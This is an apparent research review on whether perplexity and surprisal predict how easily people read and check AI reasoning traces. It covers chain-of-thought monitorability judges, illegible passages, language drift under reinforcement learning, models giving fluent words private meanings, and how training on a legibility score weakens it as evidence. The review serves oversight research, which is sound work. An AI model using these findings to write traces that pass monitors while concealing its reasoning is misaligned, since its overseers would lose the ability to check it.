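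| Text | Readers | Perplexity | Mean total duration | Words skipped or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 39 | 31.5 | 359 ms | 45% |
| News reports | 98 | 46.6 | 290 ms | 60% |
| Detective novel | 30 | 60.9 | 282 ms | 51% |

The lower a text's perplexity, the longer people spent on each word, which is the reverse of what would be expected if low perplexity meant easy reading. They spent the most time per word on the encyclopedia passages, which had the lowest perplexity, and the least on the novel, which had the highest. The perplexity gap of about one bit per token should have made the passages about 4 ms per word faster to read than the novel, but they were 77 ms per word slower.

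If skipped words are counted as zero, the averages become roughly 200 ms for the encyclopedia passages, 140 ms for the novel and 115 ms for the news. The encyclopedia passages, which have the lowest perplexity, are still the slowest, but the news is now read faster than the novel. These figures are approximate because the skipped share includes some missing data.

These results don't show that low perplexity slows readers down, because the collections differed in other ways. Each had its own readers, so slower reading could reflect the readers rather than the text. The tasks differed too, since people who read the encyclopedia passages answered comprehension questions after each one, which encourages careful reading. Someone who has read fifty pages of a novel knows its characters and plot, while each encyclopedia passage starts on a new subject.

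Perplexity also differs between genres for reasons that have little to do with readers. Encyclopedia articles follow conventions that a model can learn from many examples, but a reader new to the subject still has to take in the facts. Three collections are too few to separate these influences.

### Why the two kinds of comparison disagree

In the Chinese comparison, the texts differ in content, genre and readers as well as in surprisal. The simplified news comparison controls for these differences, because both versions tell the same story and the experimenters assigned them to readers at random. The two methods can give opposite answers even when surprisal slows readers equally in both. An invented example has two articles, one about gardening and one about central banks, each in two versions.

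| | Average surprisal | Time per word |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, original | 5.4 bits | 230 ms |
| Gardening, simplified | 5.1 bits | 222 ms |
| Central banks, original | 4.8 bits | 262 ms |
| Central banks, simplified | 4.5 bits | 254 ms |

Within each article, the version with lower surprisal takes 8 ms less per word to read. But the article about central banks has lower surprisal than the other article and takes longer to read. Financial reports reuse phrases, so the model predicts them well, but many readers don't know what a repo rate is. Someone who ignored the topics and ran one correlation over all four rows would conclude that higher surprisal makes reading easier.

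Topic can also make surprisal look like a better predictor than it is, because texts on hard topics often have words that are longer, rarer and less expected. The 2025 version of the news study found higher correlations for every measure when it scored the original or the simplified texts separately instead of comparing versions. The traditional formulas Dale-Chall and, in some cases, Coleman-Liau then did about as well as surprisal.

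Part of that increase is statistical. Unrelated sentences differ more in surprisal than two versions of one sentence do, and this wider range tends to raise the correlation. Each change between versions is also a difference between two noisy averages, so it contains the noise of both. A lower correlation in the controlled comparison therefore does not necessarily mean that surprisal has a weaker effect.

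A weakness of the controlled comparison is that editors never change surprisal alone. They split sentences, replace rare words and delete details, all at once. Two students who classified the edits found paraphrases, deletions and splits. A heavily edited sentence will tend to change more on every measure than one with a single replaced word, so surprisal may partly measure how much editing took place. The near tie with word length on total duration is consistent with this.

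To show that lower surprisal itself makes a text easier to read, an experiment would need to compare wordings that match in length, word frequency and sentence structure and differ only in how predictable the words are. Single-sentence experiments come close when they put the same word in a predictable and an unpredictable context. This is much harder with whole paragraphs, because the context a writer changes to make one word more predictable is also part of the text being compared.

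## Reading ease, understanding and the legibility of reasoning traces

An editor who simplifies a news article wants people to read it faster and to understand it. Someone who inspects a reasoning trace also wants to check its claims. A text can meet one of these aims without meeting the others.

Sullivan and Koller give an example from a small model trained with reinforcement learning to solve arithmetic problems. John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. In its trace, the model labels the $100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracts $30 and gives $70 as the cost of the grooming. The words are common and the arithmetic is right, so most people would probably read it quickly. A reader who had not seen the problem would conclude that the dog cost $100, but one with the problem at hand could spot the mix-up in seconds.

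### Reading speed and understanding

Researchers who record reading times often ask comprehension questions only to check that participants are paying attention. Oh and Schuler, for instance, dropped readers who did badly on them. This makes the reading times more reliable, but it also removes many of the people who read the text without understanding it.

Where researchers reported comprehension scores, slower reading sometimes went with worse understanding. Huang and colleagues' garden-path sentences and Schuckart and colleagues' colour task both slowed readers, who also understood less. But people also slow down to read carefully, as the Chinese readers who expected questions after each encyclopedia passage may have done. We therefore cannot tell from a long reading time alone whether a reader was careful or confused.

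A normal reading time also does not show that the reader has understood, since some people who read straight through a garden-path sentence may not have noticed that their first interpretation was wrong.

### Tests with people who read traces

There appears to be no eye-tracking or self-paced reading study of reasoning traces as of October 2026. A few studies have tested how well people understand traces, asked them to rate traces, or timed them as they checked answers.

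*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared raw traces with two interactive visualisations. For the visualisations, a language model divided each trace into labelled phases and summarised them, and readers could open the original text behind each summary. The 18 participants understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either visualisation than with the raw text, and reported less effort.

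Raw traces are hard to read partly because they are long. Felder and colleagues cite a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, that wrote over 15,000 tokens on average per maths question. At 1.5 tokens per word and 200 ms per word, one such trace would take more than half an hour to read, even if every sentence were easy.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate reasoning traces for questions about events that overlap in time. Each person saw five examples of one type of trace. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations, and a fixed procedure produced another type by picking out the relevant facts.

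| Rating | Raw DeepSeek-R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps (higher is better) | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found the raw traces hardest to follow, but three of the four fine-tuned models were most accurate when trained on those traces. The summaries were limited to 100 words, so length may explain much of the difference in ratings. The researchers also asked participants whether they had understood but did not test them.

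*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) comes closer to testing whether readers can check a trace. Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 answer the same problems in six formats, including a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in order. They kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the traces. The 50 participants preferred the plans and the lists of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain chains. With the formats they preferred, they also more often reported errors in correct traces, trusted the answers highly and showed little willingness to verify them. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, so the results may not apply to traces of thousands of words.

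*HoT* (2025) timed 63 students as they checked a model's answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems. The students were faster when highlights marked the facts the model had taken from the question. These times include deciding as well as reading, so they do not isolate reading ease.

### Grading legibility and coverage

Human tests are slow, so developers also use language models as judges. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind score each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and, separately, for coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Their instructions to the judge illustrate the difference with a question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

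| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Complete derivation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only the statement that the model must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, without mention of the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 3 |
| A story about a lake where clouds take the shape of the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Complete derivation, then a wrong turn to an invented "Newton's law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

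The last trace gets full marks because neither score measures whether the reasoning is correct. Emmons and colleagues ask whether a person could spot bad reasoning by reading the trace, and here a person could.

To test Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, the researchers deliberately damaged good traces. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility scores to half the maximum or less, while deleting steps mainly lowered coverage. They then graded traces from five reasoning models, using only difficult benchmark problems that the models had solved. Legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. No trace scored below 2 for legibility. When the judge deducted marks, its usual criticism was that the trace was circular or convoluted. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Qwen3's legibility score fell to 93.6%.

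DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 99.2% for legibility, yet Bhambri and colleagues' participants found traces from the same model the hardest to follow. The tasks differed, and so did the standards for judging the traces. The judge's instructions do not penalise long traces or wrong turns, and a model does not get tired or frustrated as a person does. Checks on the judge show that it detects gibberish and missing steps, but not how well people understand the traces it scores highly.

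### Illegible passages

Some traces contain passages that people cannot follow. Sullivan and Koller reproduce one from GPT-5 that came to light during an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In it, the stray phrase "Ear illusions" appears between remarks about writing code.

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid traces. Removing them made the models' answers considerably worse, so the models seemed to make some use of text that people could not read.

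The evidence on DeepSeek-R1 has since weakened. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist re-ran Jose's code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, but ran the model through a different hosting company. GPT-4o graded illegibility in both runs, giving higher scores to less legible traces.

| | Jose's run | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
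| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

About a fifth of the traces from Jose's run scored 7 or more for illegibility, whereas none in the re-run scored above 5. On the questions that had produced the least legible traces, 78% of answers were wrong in Jose's run and 48% in the re-run. A faulty installation of the model therefore probably caused much of the gibberish. In a comment on the post, Jose agreed that bad installations had contaminated his results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. He added that the judge had sometimes given high illegibility scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

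Training can also produce illegible text. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on maths problems. Several training settings produced accurate models whose traces contained nonsensical tokens, especially at high temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more random.

### Whether a weaker model can continue the trace

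In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito measure how useful a trace is to a weaker model. They give the weaker model longer and longer openings of the trace, let it continue from each one, and record whether it reaches the correct answer. Their main score, transfer utility, is the average success rate across these openings. For example, if the openings are a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a trace, the trace scores 75% when the weaker model succeeds with every opening except the shortest, and 25% when it succeeds only with the whole trace.

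They compared this score with measures of efficiency, including a trace's length, the share of steps that nearly repeat an earlier one, and the number of times the model abandons an approach. They used about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. The weaker models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. The table shows six of the 12 models, where rank 1 means the most useful or the shortest traces.

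| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues mainly found that more accurate models tended to write traces that helped weaker models less (correlation −0.39). There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which combined high accuracy with the most useful traces. Longer traces generally helped more (correlation 0.68), perhaps because they spell out steps that a strong model could skip. But extra length is a burden for human readers, and the study did not test people, so the score cannot simply stand in for human legibility.

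The researchers tested whether the score predicts how well weak models can check a trace. On maths, when a weak model flagged a trace as wrong, it was right more often if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On the science questions, the relation disappeared once they controlled for length, possibly because the weak models lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning.

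### Measuring language drift

Sullivan and Koller ask whether reinforcement learning itself pushes traces away from ordinary language. They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $P$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for it, $\pi$ is the model's distribution, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Levy applied to readers' beliefs. The expectation averages over problems. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows when the model assigns little probability to text that people would write.

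Drift in this sense differs from illegibility. Suppose people word a step in two ways equally often and almost never write gibberish.

| | First wording | Second wording | Gibberish | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | Almost 0% | 0 bits |
| Model A | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 4.0 bits |
| Model B | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.15 bits |

Model A always writes readable text but has far more drift than model B, which writes gibberish one time in ten. Measuring the divergence from the model to people instead would penalise the gibberish much more heavily.

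Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The reward does not depend on the trace, so a model can move towards traces that people would almost never write, as long as the right answer follows. Supervised fine-tuning puts a finite limit on drift because the model learns from a fixed set of example traces. These results concern what each kind of training allows, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

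Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they conclude that developers may be unable to keep traces monitorable without losing performance. But the proof relies on differences between the model's answers and people's. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer, while people sometimes give others, so its drift is infinite even if every trace is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come from the answers alone, but argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept writing humanlike traces would have to attach right answers to wrong reasoning. However, the model could also use ordinary language to write correct reasoning that few people would have thought of. That would count as drift without making the trace harder to follow, so the theorem does not show that legibility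 must fall as performance rises.

They trained three small models (Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen with 1.5 billion) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They trained each model with both methods, five times per method. Nobody can calculate the true distribution of human language, so they measured legibility instead. They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other small models to guess the final answer without seeing the problem. A guess counted as a success if it matched the answer that the full trace led to, even if that answer was wrong.

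The table compares the two methods. A negative difference means that traces were less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Difference in legibility, versions with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
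| Difference when models trained the same way are the readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Reinforcement learning made traces less legible for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Before training, it often gave the right answer and then kept writing new problems, so it mostly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, which Sullivan and Koller think brought new ways of writing with it. Three models are a small sample for testing this explanation, especially since Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting skill.

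In the last row, the readers were models of the same type, trained by the same method with a different random seed. After reinforcement learning, the Llama and Gemma models were worse at reading traces from another seed of the same model than their supervised counterparts were. The runs seem to have diverged, so a second copy of a model trained on the same problems might be a poor monitor of the first.

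The test does not fully separate odd language from muddled reasoning. One problem asks how many sheep three cities have together. After supervised training, Llama adds all three numbers in one step and gets 260. After reinforcement learning, it first gives 240 as the total for all three cities, then adds the 20 sheep it had left out. A reader model that receives the trace only up to the first total would probably answer 240, which is wrong, even though every word is ordinary. Matching the models for accuracy only partly solves this, because two models can be wrong equally often and still differ in how clearly they set out their steps.

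Sullivan and Koller point out that they used only small models and one dataset, and that the drift they saw was much milder than the illegible passages in some frontier models' traces. The readers were also small models, with between 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters, and a person might be able to follow a trace that they could not.

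## What the reading evidence implies for scoring reasoning traces by perplexity

Some developers already treat low perplexity as a sign of good reasoning text. *GFRIEND* (2025), a method for training models to judge answers from a few labelled examples, generates several chains of thought per example and gives those with lower perplexity more weight in training. The paper's rationale is that text to which a model assigns high confidence tends to be coherent and fluent. Anyone who goes on to conclude that people can follow such a trace relies on five claims:

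1. Readers slow down on words they do not expect.
2. The reference model's probabilities match the reader's.
3. The relation between surprisal and reading time survives averaging over a whole text.
4. A person who reads a trace quickly can also follow and check it.
5. Results from edited prose carry over to reasoning traces.

If any of these fails, a low score no longer shows that a trace is legible.

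### What the reader expects and what the scorer expects

The best-supported claim is that readers slow down on unexpected words, but the effect is only a few milliseconds per bit of surprisal. It may be smaller for someone inspecting a trace, who usually has a question in mind, such as whether the model plans to cheat. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found a weaker effect of surprisal in people who knew the question before they read. Readers also slow down far more than surprisal predicts on sentences they have to reanalyse.

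Inverse scaling weakens the claim that the reference model's probabilities match the reader's. Large models predict rare words much better than readers seem to, and traces on technical subjects contain many rare words. A large model's training data may also include many copies of the standard solution to a well-known problem. A trace that repeats this solution will then have very low surprisal, while a reader who has never met it has to work through every step. A large reference model should therefore understate difficulty just where a person struggles. This is an inference from studies of prose, and nobody has tested it on traces.

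The choice of scorer could reverse a comparison between two traces. In an invented example, a 1,000-word trace contains 50 technical terms, and a second version replaces each with a common word. The other 950 words average 4 bits under a small scorer and 3.5 under a large one. The technical terms average 12 bits under the small scorer but only 3 under the large one, which predicts them from context. The common replacements average 5 bits under both. Replacing the terms therefore lowers the trace's perplexity under the small scorer but raises it under the large one.

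| Average surprisal | Small scorer | Large scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Version with technical terms | 4.40 bits | 3.48 bits |
| Version with common words | 4.05 bits | 3.58 bits |

The small scorer rates the plain version as easier, while the large scorer rates the technical one as easier. When researchers compared two versions of the same news article, the large models' errors probably cancelled in part, because both versions kept the same names. Here the errors would not cancel, because the two versions differ in their technical terms.

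A small scorer should therefore track reading time better. On the news articles that Gruteke Klein and colleagues used, Pythia-70M had the best fit of 30 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. But a small scorer makes less use of distant context, and an n-gram model uses only the last few words. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives an example in which a trace works out that 4 of 40 students are absent, states that 40 − 4 = 36 are present, and then multiplies 36 by 3/4. Deleting the sentence with the subtraction leaves the 36 unexplained and makes the solution harder to follow. An n-gram model limited to the previous four words could give "36" nearly the same surprisal either way, whereas a model that uses the whole trace should give it a higher surprisal after the deletion. Small and large scorers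 are likely to miss different problems, which is a reason to report both.

### What an average over a trace contains

In the news study, the lower-surprisal version of a text tended to be easier to read, but comparisons between unrelated texts gave mixed results. Comparing traces from two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) on the same problems falls between these cases, because the traces share a topic but may differ in length and in how they solve the problem.

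Perplexity also mixes two properties of the model that writes the traces. Call that model the policy, $P$, and the reference model $Q$. For any trace $x$,

$$-\log_2 Q(x) = -\log_2 P(x) + \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

because the two terms containing $P(x)$ cancel. Averaging both sides over the traces that the policy writes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[-\log_2 Q(x)\right] = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

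The left side is the average total surprisal of a trace under the reference model. $H(P)$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its writing is. $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model. Dividing both sides by the average number of tokens in a trace gives bits per token, and two raised to that number is the perplexity of the whole set of traces.

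The table applies this to three invented policies, with all figures in bits per token except the perplexity.

| Policy | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes varied, ordinary prose | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Always repeats one stock sentence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Writes prose with many garbled passages | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 32 |

The second policy repeats a sentence like "Let me check this step again" until it reaches the length limit. It has no entropy because it always writes the same thing, and its perplexity is by far the lowest, although its traces contain no reasoning. It is exactly as far from the reference model as the policy that writes ordinary prose, so their difference in perplexity comes entirely from entropy.

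A low perplexity for repetitive text is realistic if the reference model is a modern transformer. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite 2023 research on induction heads, parts of these networks that recognise a sequence from earlier in the text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *Landscape of Thoughts* showed that real traces can score about as low, so low perplexity alone cannot distinguish a sound trace from an empty one.

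Training can push a policy towards low entropy even without a reward for low perplexity. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a comparison run that collapsed into short, low-entropy traces, which a judge model consistently scored as poor. If the reference model assigned their wording high probability, their perplexity scores would have improved during the collapse.

Developers who can compute the policy's own probabilities can separate the divergence from the entropy. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) estimates the divergence by sampling responses from a reasoning model, scoring each one under both that model and the instruction-tuned model it came from, and averaging the difference in log-likelihood. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, training for reasoning changed behaviour much more than standard instruction tuning did, and supervised fine-tuning changed it most. The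 paper also warns that small differences per token add up over long traces. A difference of 0.05 bits per token comes to 100 bits over 2,000 tokens, so estimates need to be divided by length when comparing models whose traces differ in length.

### The drift measure runs the other way

Perplexity depends on how much probability the reference gives to what the model writes, whereas Sullivan and Koller's language drift depends on how much probability the model gives to what people write. The policy that repeats a stock sentence has the best perplexity in the table above, but its drift is infinite because it gives no probability to anything else people would write.

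Drift and perplexity can also rank two models in opposite orders. In the example from the previous section, model A almost always uses just one of the two wordings people use, and model B uses both but writes gibberish one time in ten. Suppose the reference matches people exactly and gives gibberish a probability of one in a million.

| Bits per step | Model A (one wording) | Model B (some gibberish) |
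|---|---|---|
| Drift, from people to the model | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| Divergence, from the model to the reference | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Entropy of the model | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Average surprisal under the reference | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Model A has higher drift, but model B, which sometimes writes nonsense, has higher average surprisal. Perplexity is therefore more useful for spotting illegible text. Drift is better for detecting that a model has stopped using most of the language people use, which may matter for other reasons.

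Neither quantity is exact in practice. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the instruction-tuned models they used as stand-ins for human language have probably drifted from it too. Any reference model a developer might use to compute perplexity has the same problem.

### Following a trace and checking it

Even if low perplexity did mean quick reading, people might not understand the trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* points out that a trace can be coherent from sentence to sentence and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. Each sentence would then be easy to read, but the reader would be unable to say why the conclusion follows.

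*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a trace the model relied on. (This is Mosh Levy, not the Roger Levy of surprisal theory.) The researchers took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. For a given sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the given sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the one cause from four earlier sentences. As a hint, participants saw what the model wrote after the deletion.

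Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. The median response took 44 seconds, and people who spent longer on a question were no more accurate. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21%, below chance, on Qwen's.

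These results are a reason not to read a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, but they are weaker evidence about whether people can check the argument. In one question, about a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because deleting that remark changed how the model continued. The remark contains no information about the problem, and a reader could follow and verify every calculation without guessing that it mattered.

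Words can also acquire a private meaning while the text stays fluent. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained one model to describe a picture and another to choose it from two pictures. In one version, the first model could only select from captions that people had written. As the researchers let training change more parts of both models, the models' joint success rose from 88% to 96%, while the success of human listeners fell from 92% to 88%. In one case, the trained listener chose correctly from the caption "Mike has a hat", although it was true of both pictures, because training had in effect given the caption a further meaning that the two models shared. A perplexity score would not detect this change, since the caption is an ordinary English sentence.

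### From edited prose to traces

Reasoning traces are full of material that surprisal studies left out, such as equations, abandoned sentences, notes and sudden changes of plan. A reader may skip an equation entirely or spend a minute on it, so there is no reason to expect the same number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal as in those studies.

The closest existing data are in *EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2024), a collection of eye movements from 107 native English speakers reading texts by three language models. The models wrote six types of text using five decoding strategies, which are ways of choosing the next word from a model's probabilities. Because the collection includes the probabilities the models assigned as they wrote, it could show whether the relation between surprisal and reading time holds for machine-written text whose entropy varies, but not whether it holds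 for long chains of reasoning.

### The case for perplexity as an alarm

Scoring a trace by perplexity takes little compute, because a small reference model has to process it only once and generates no text. A developer could therefore score every trace from a training run, whereas a human study or a strong judge model could cover only a sample. Perplexity is also sensitive to badly garbled text. Suppose a 1,000-token trace averages 2 bits per token and 50 of its tokens turn into gibberish at 14 bits each. The average rises to 2.6 bits and the perplexity from 4 to about 6.1. Five such tokens would raise the perplexity only to about 4.2, so a developer should also record the highest average over short stretches of the trace.

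Lazaridou and colleagues provide some evidence from human listeners. They measured each message's log-probability under a fixed language model, where values closer to zero mean a more predictable message. They compared these log-probabilities with how often people picked the right picture, where guessing would give 50%.

| How the model learned to describe pictures | Log-probability of messages | Human success |
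|---|---|---|
| From captions only, always choosing the likeliest word | −8.6 | 78% |
| Caption model unchanged, second component selects among its captions | −10.0 | 86% |
| From captions and reward together, with little weight on captions | −18.1 | 71% |
| From captions, then reward, with a penalty for leaving ordinary language | −11.8 | 69% |
| From captions, then reward, without the penalty | −442 | 62% |

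The last model wrote messages such as "it is camping camping" followed by more of the same word, which the score easily detected. The score ranked the other models poorly, and people did best with messages slightly less predictable than the plain captions. For individual messages within a model, log-probability significantly predicted human success in only three of nine models. The "camping" messages also show that repetition does not always lower perplexity. The researchers' reference model assigned the repeated word a very low probability, whereas a transformer that has learned to continue repetitions could assign it a very high one.

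Mixed languages are a similar case. According to the judge in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switches to Chinese, whatever the language of the question. A reference model should assign very high surprisal to text that switches language every few words. But a multilingual reference model might assign high surprisal only to the first words of a long Chinese passage and treat the rest as being as predictable as English. A simple language detector would work better on such passages.

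The most defensible use of perplexity is to compare a model with its own earlier checkpoint. The developer would score traces from both checkpoints using the same reference model, problems and sampling settings, then take the difference in average surprisal for each problem. Using the same problems removes the effect of topic. The sampling settings must also match because a higher temperature raises the entropy of the traces, which raises their perplexity.

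A checkpoint's perplexity could also fall simply because the model solves more problems. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement* removed different steps from the worked examples in a prompt and measured the model's perplexity and accuracy. Lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on three kinds of maths problem, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.997. Comparing perplexity only on problems that both checkpoints solve would reduce the effect of accuracy.

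A rise in perplexity is therefore a good reason to read some traces. It may be harmless, since new notation, more varied wording or an unusual but clear argument would all raise the score. A flat or falling score is some evidence that the model has not begun to write large amounts of text that the reference model scores like gibberish. It is not evidence against repetition, missing steps, words used with private meanings, jargon that the reference model predicts well but the reader doesn't know, or excessive length.

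### What happens if developers train on the score

A developer who sees perplexity rise may want to add a perplexity term to the reward. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tried something close to this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. They trained two small translation models, one from French to English and one from that English to German. Training rewarded the pair for good German, so nothing required the intermediate text to stay English. In some runs they also rewarded English to which a fixed language model assigned high probability, and in others they further rewarded English that matched a picture of the scene. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

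| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Plus reward for likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Plus rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The reward for likely English recovered most of what the English had lost, and the German improved too. But models trained with this reward alone wrote English that was slightly more probable under the language model, and further from the human translation, than models that also had the picture reward. They used a smaller vocabulary than before and overused common words and quotation marks, which were frequent in the language model's training text. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and sends "democracy is a political system", which is fluent but has the wrong meaning.

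Meanings did shift in the experiment. One model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human translation had "child". The researchers found such swaps mainly in models trained on the German reward alone, less often with the reward for likely English, and never when the models also had the picture reward.

Perplexity is a poor training target because, by the identity above, average surprisal is lowest for a policy that always writes the text the reference model finds most likely, whatever the problem requires. Penalising only the divergence avoids this pull towards a single text, because the divergence is lowest when the policy matches the reference. Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment used a penalty of this general kind to discourage models from leaving ordinary language. It raised human success from 62% to 69%, while the models' success with each other fell from 82% to 79%.

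The effect of training for readability on performance is uncertain. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that a penalty for mixing languages made an early reasoning model's traces more readable but harmed its results, whereas Lee and colleagues' language reward improved their model's results. Either way, a score becomes weaker evidence once developers have trained on it, because the training rewards text that scores well. Perplexity under the reference model does not measure whether the fluent wording still carries the reasoning.

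### An experiment that would decide the matter

The missing evidence is a study that measures people's reading times and understanding as they read traces, then tests how well several scorers predict the results. It would start with one open model and four or five checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that rewards only the final answer. A second run with supervised fine-tuning would show whether any change is specific to reinforcement learning. Every checkpoint would solve the same problems, which should be easy for the readers, as in Levy and colleagues' study, so that unfamiliar subject matter does not hide the effect of the writing.

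Each participant would read one trace per problem, from a randomly chosen checkpoint. Half would see a comprehension question before the trace and half only afterwards, as in Gruteke Klein and colleagues' study, where nobody could return to the text to answer. The first group would resemble a reader looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour. Some participants would read with an eye tracker, and a larger number could do self-paced reading online.

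The questions should test different kinds of understanding separately. Some would ask what a trace claims, such as what the $100 in the dog-grooming example paid for. For others, the researchers would insert one error into a copy of a trace and ask readers, who could still see the text, whether it goes wrong and where. They should also include correct traces, to identify readers who report errors everywhere. A few questions like those Levy and colleagues used would test whether people who can check an argument can also tell what the model relied on.

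For each trace, the researchers would calculate average and total surprisal under an n-gram model, Pythia-70M and a large open model, along with the policy's entropy and its divergence from each scorer. Michaelov and Levy found that the fit of n-gram surprisal to reading times varied between text collections of similar size, so the n-gram model should use counts from more than one collection. The researchers would compare these scores with simpler predictors, including length, word frequency and a judge model's rating of legibility. Each score has to predict how readers' results differ between checkpoints on the same problem, for readers and problems that were not used to fit the regression.

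Detecting a difference between checkpoints from reading time alone would require many readers or a large difference. If one checkpoint's traces average one bit more per word, a 400-word trace should take about 1.6 seconds longer to read at 4 ms per bit, which is 2% of a reading time of about 80 seconds. Readers differ by much more than that. Adding a few deliberately damaged traces, some with garbled passages and some padded with repeated sentences, would show whether the experiment can detect effects of known direction. The padded traces would also directly test whether lower perplexity means easier reading, since padding should lower perplexity under a large scorer but lengthen reading time.

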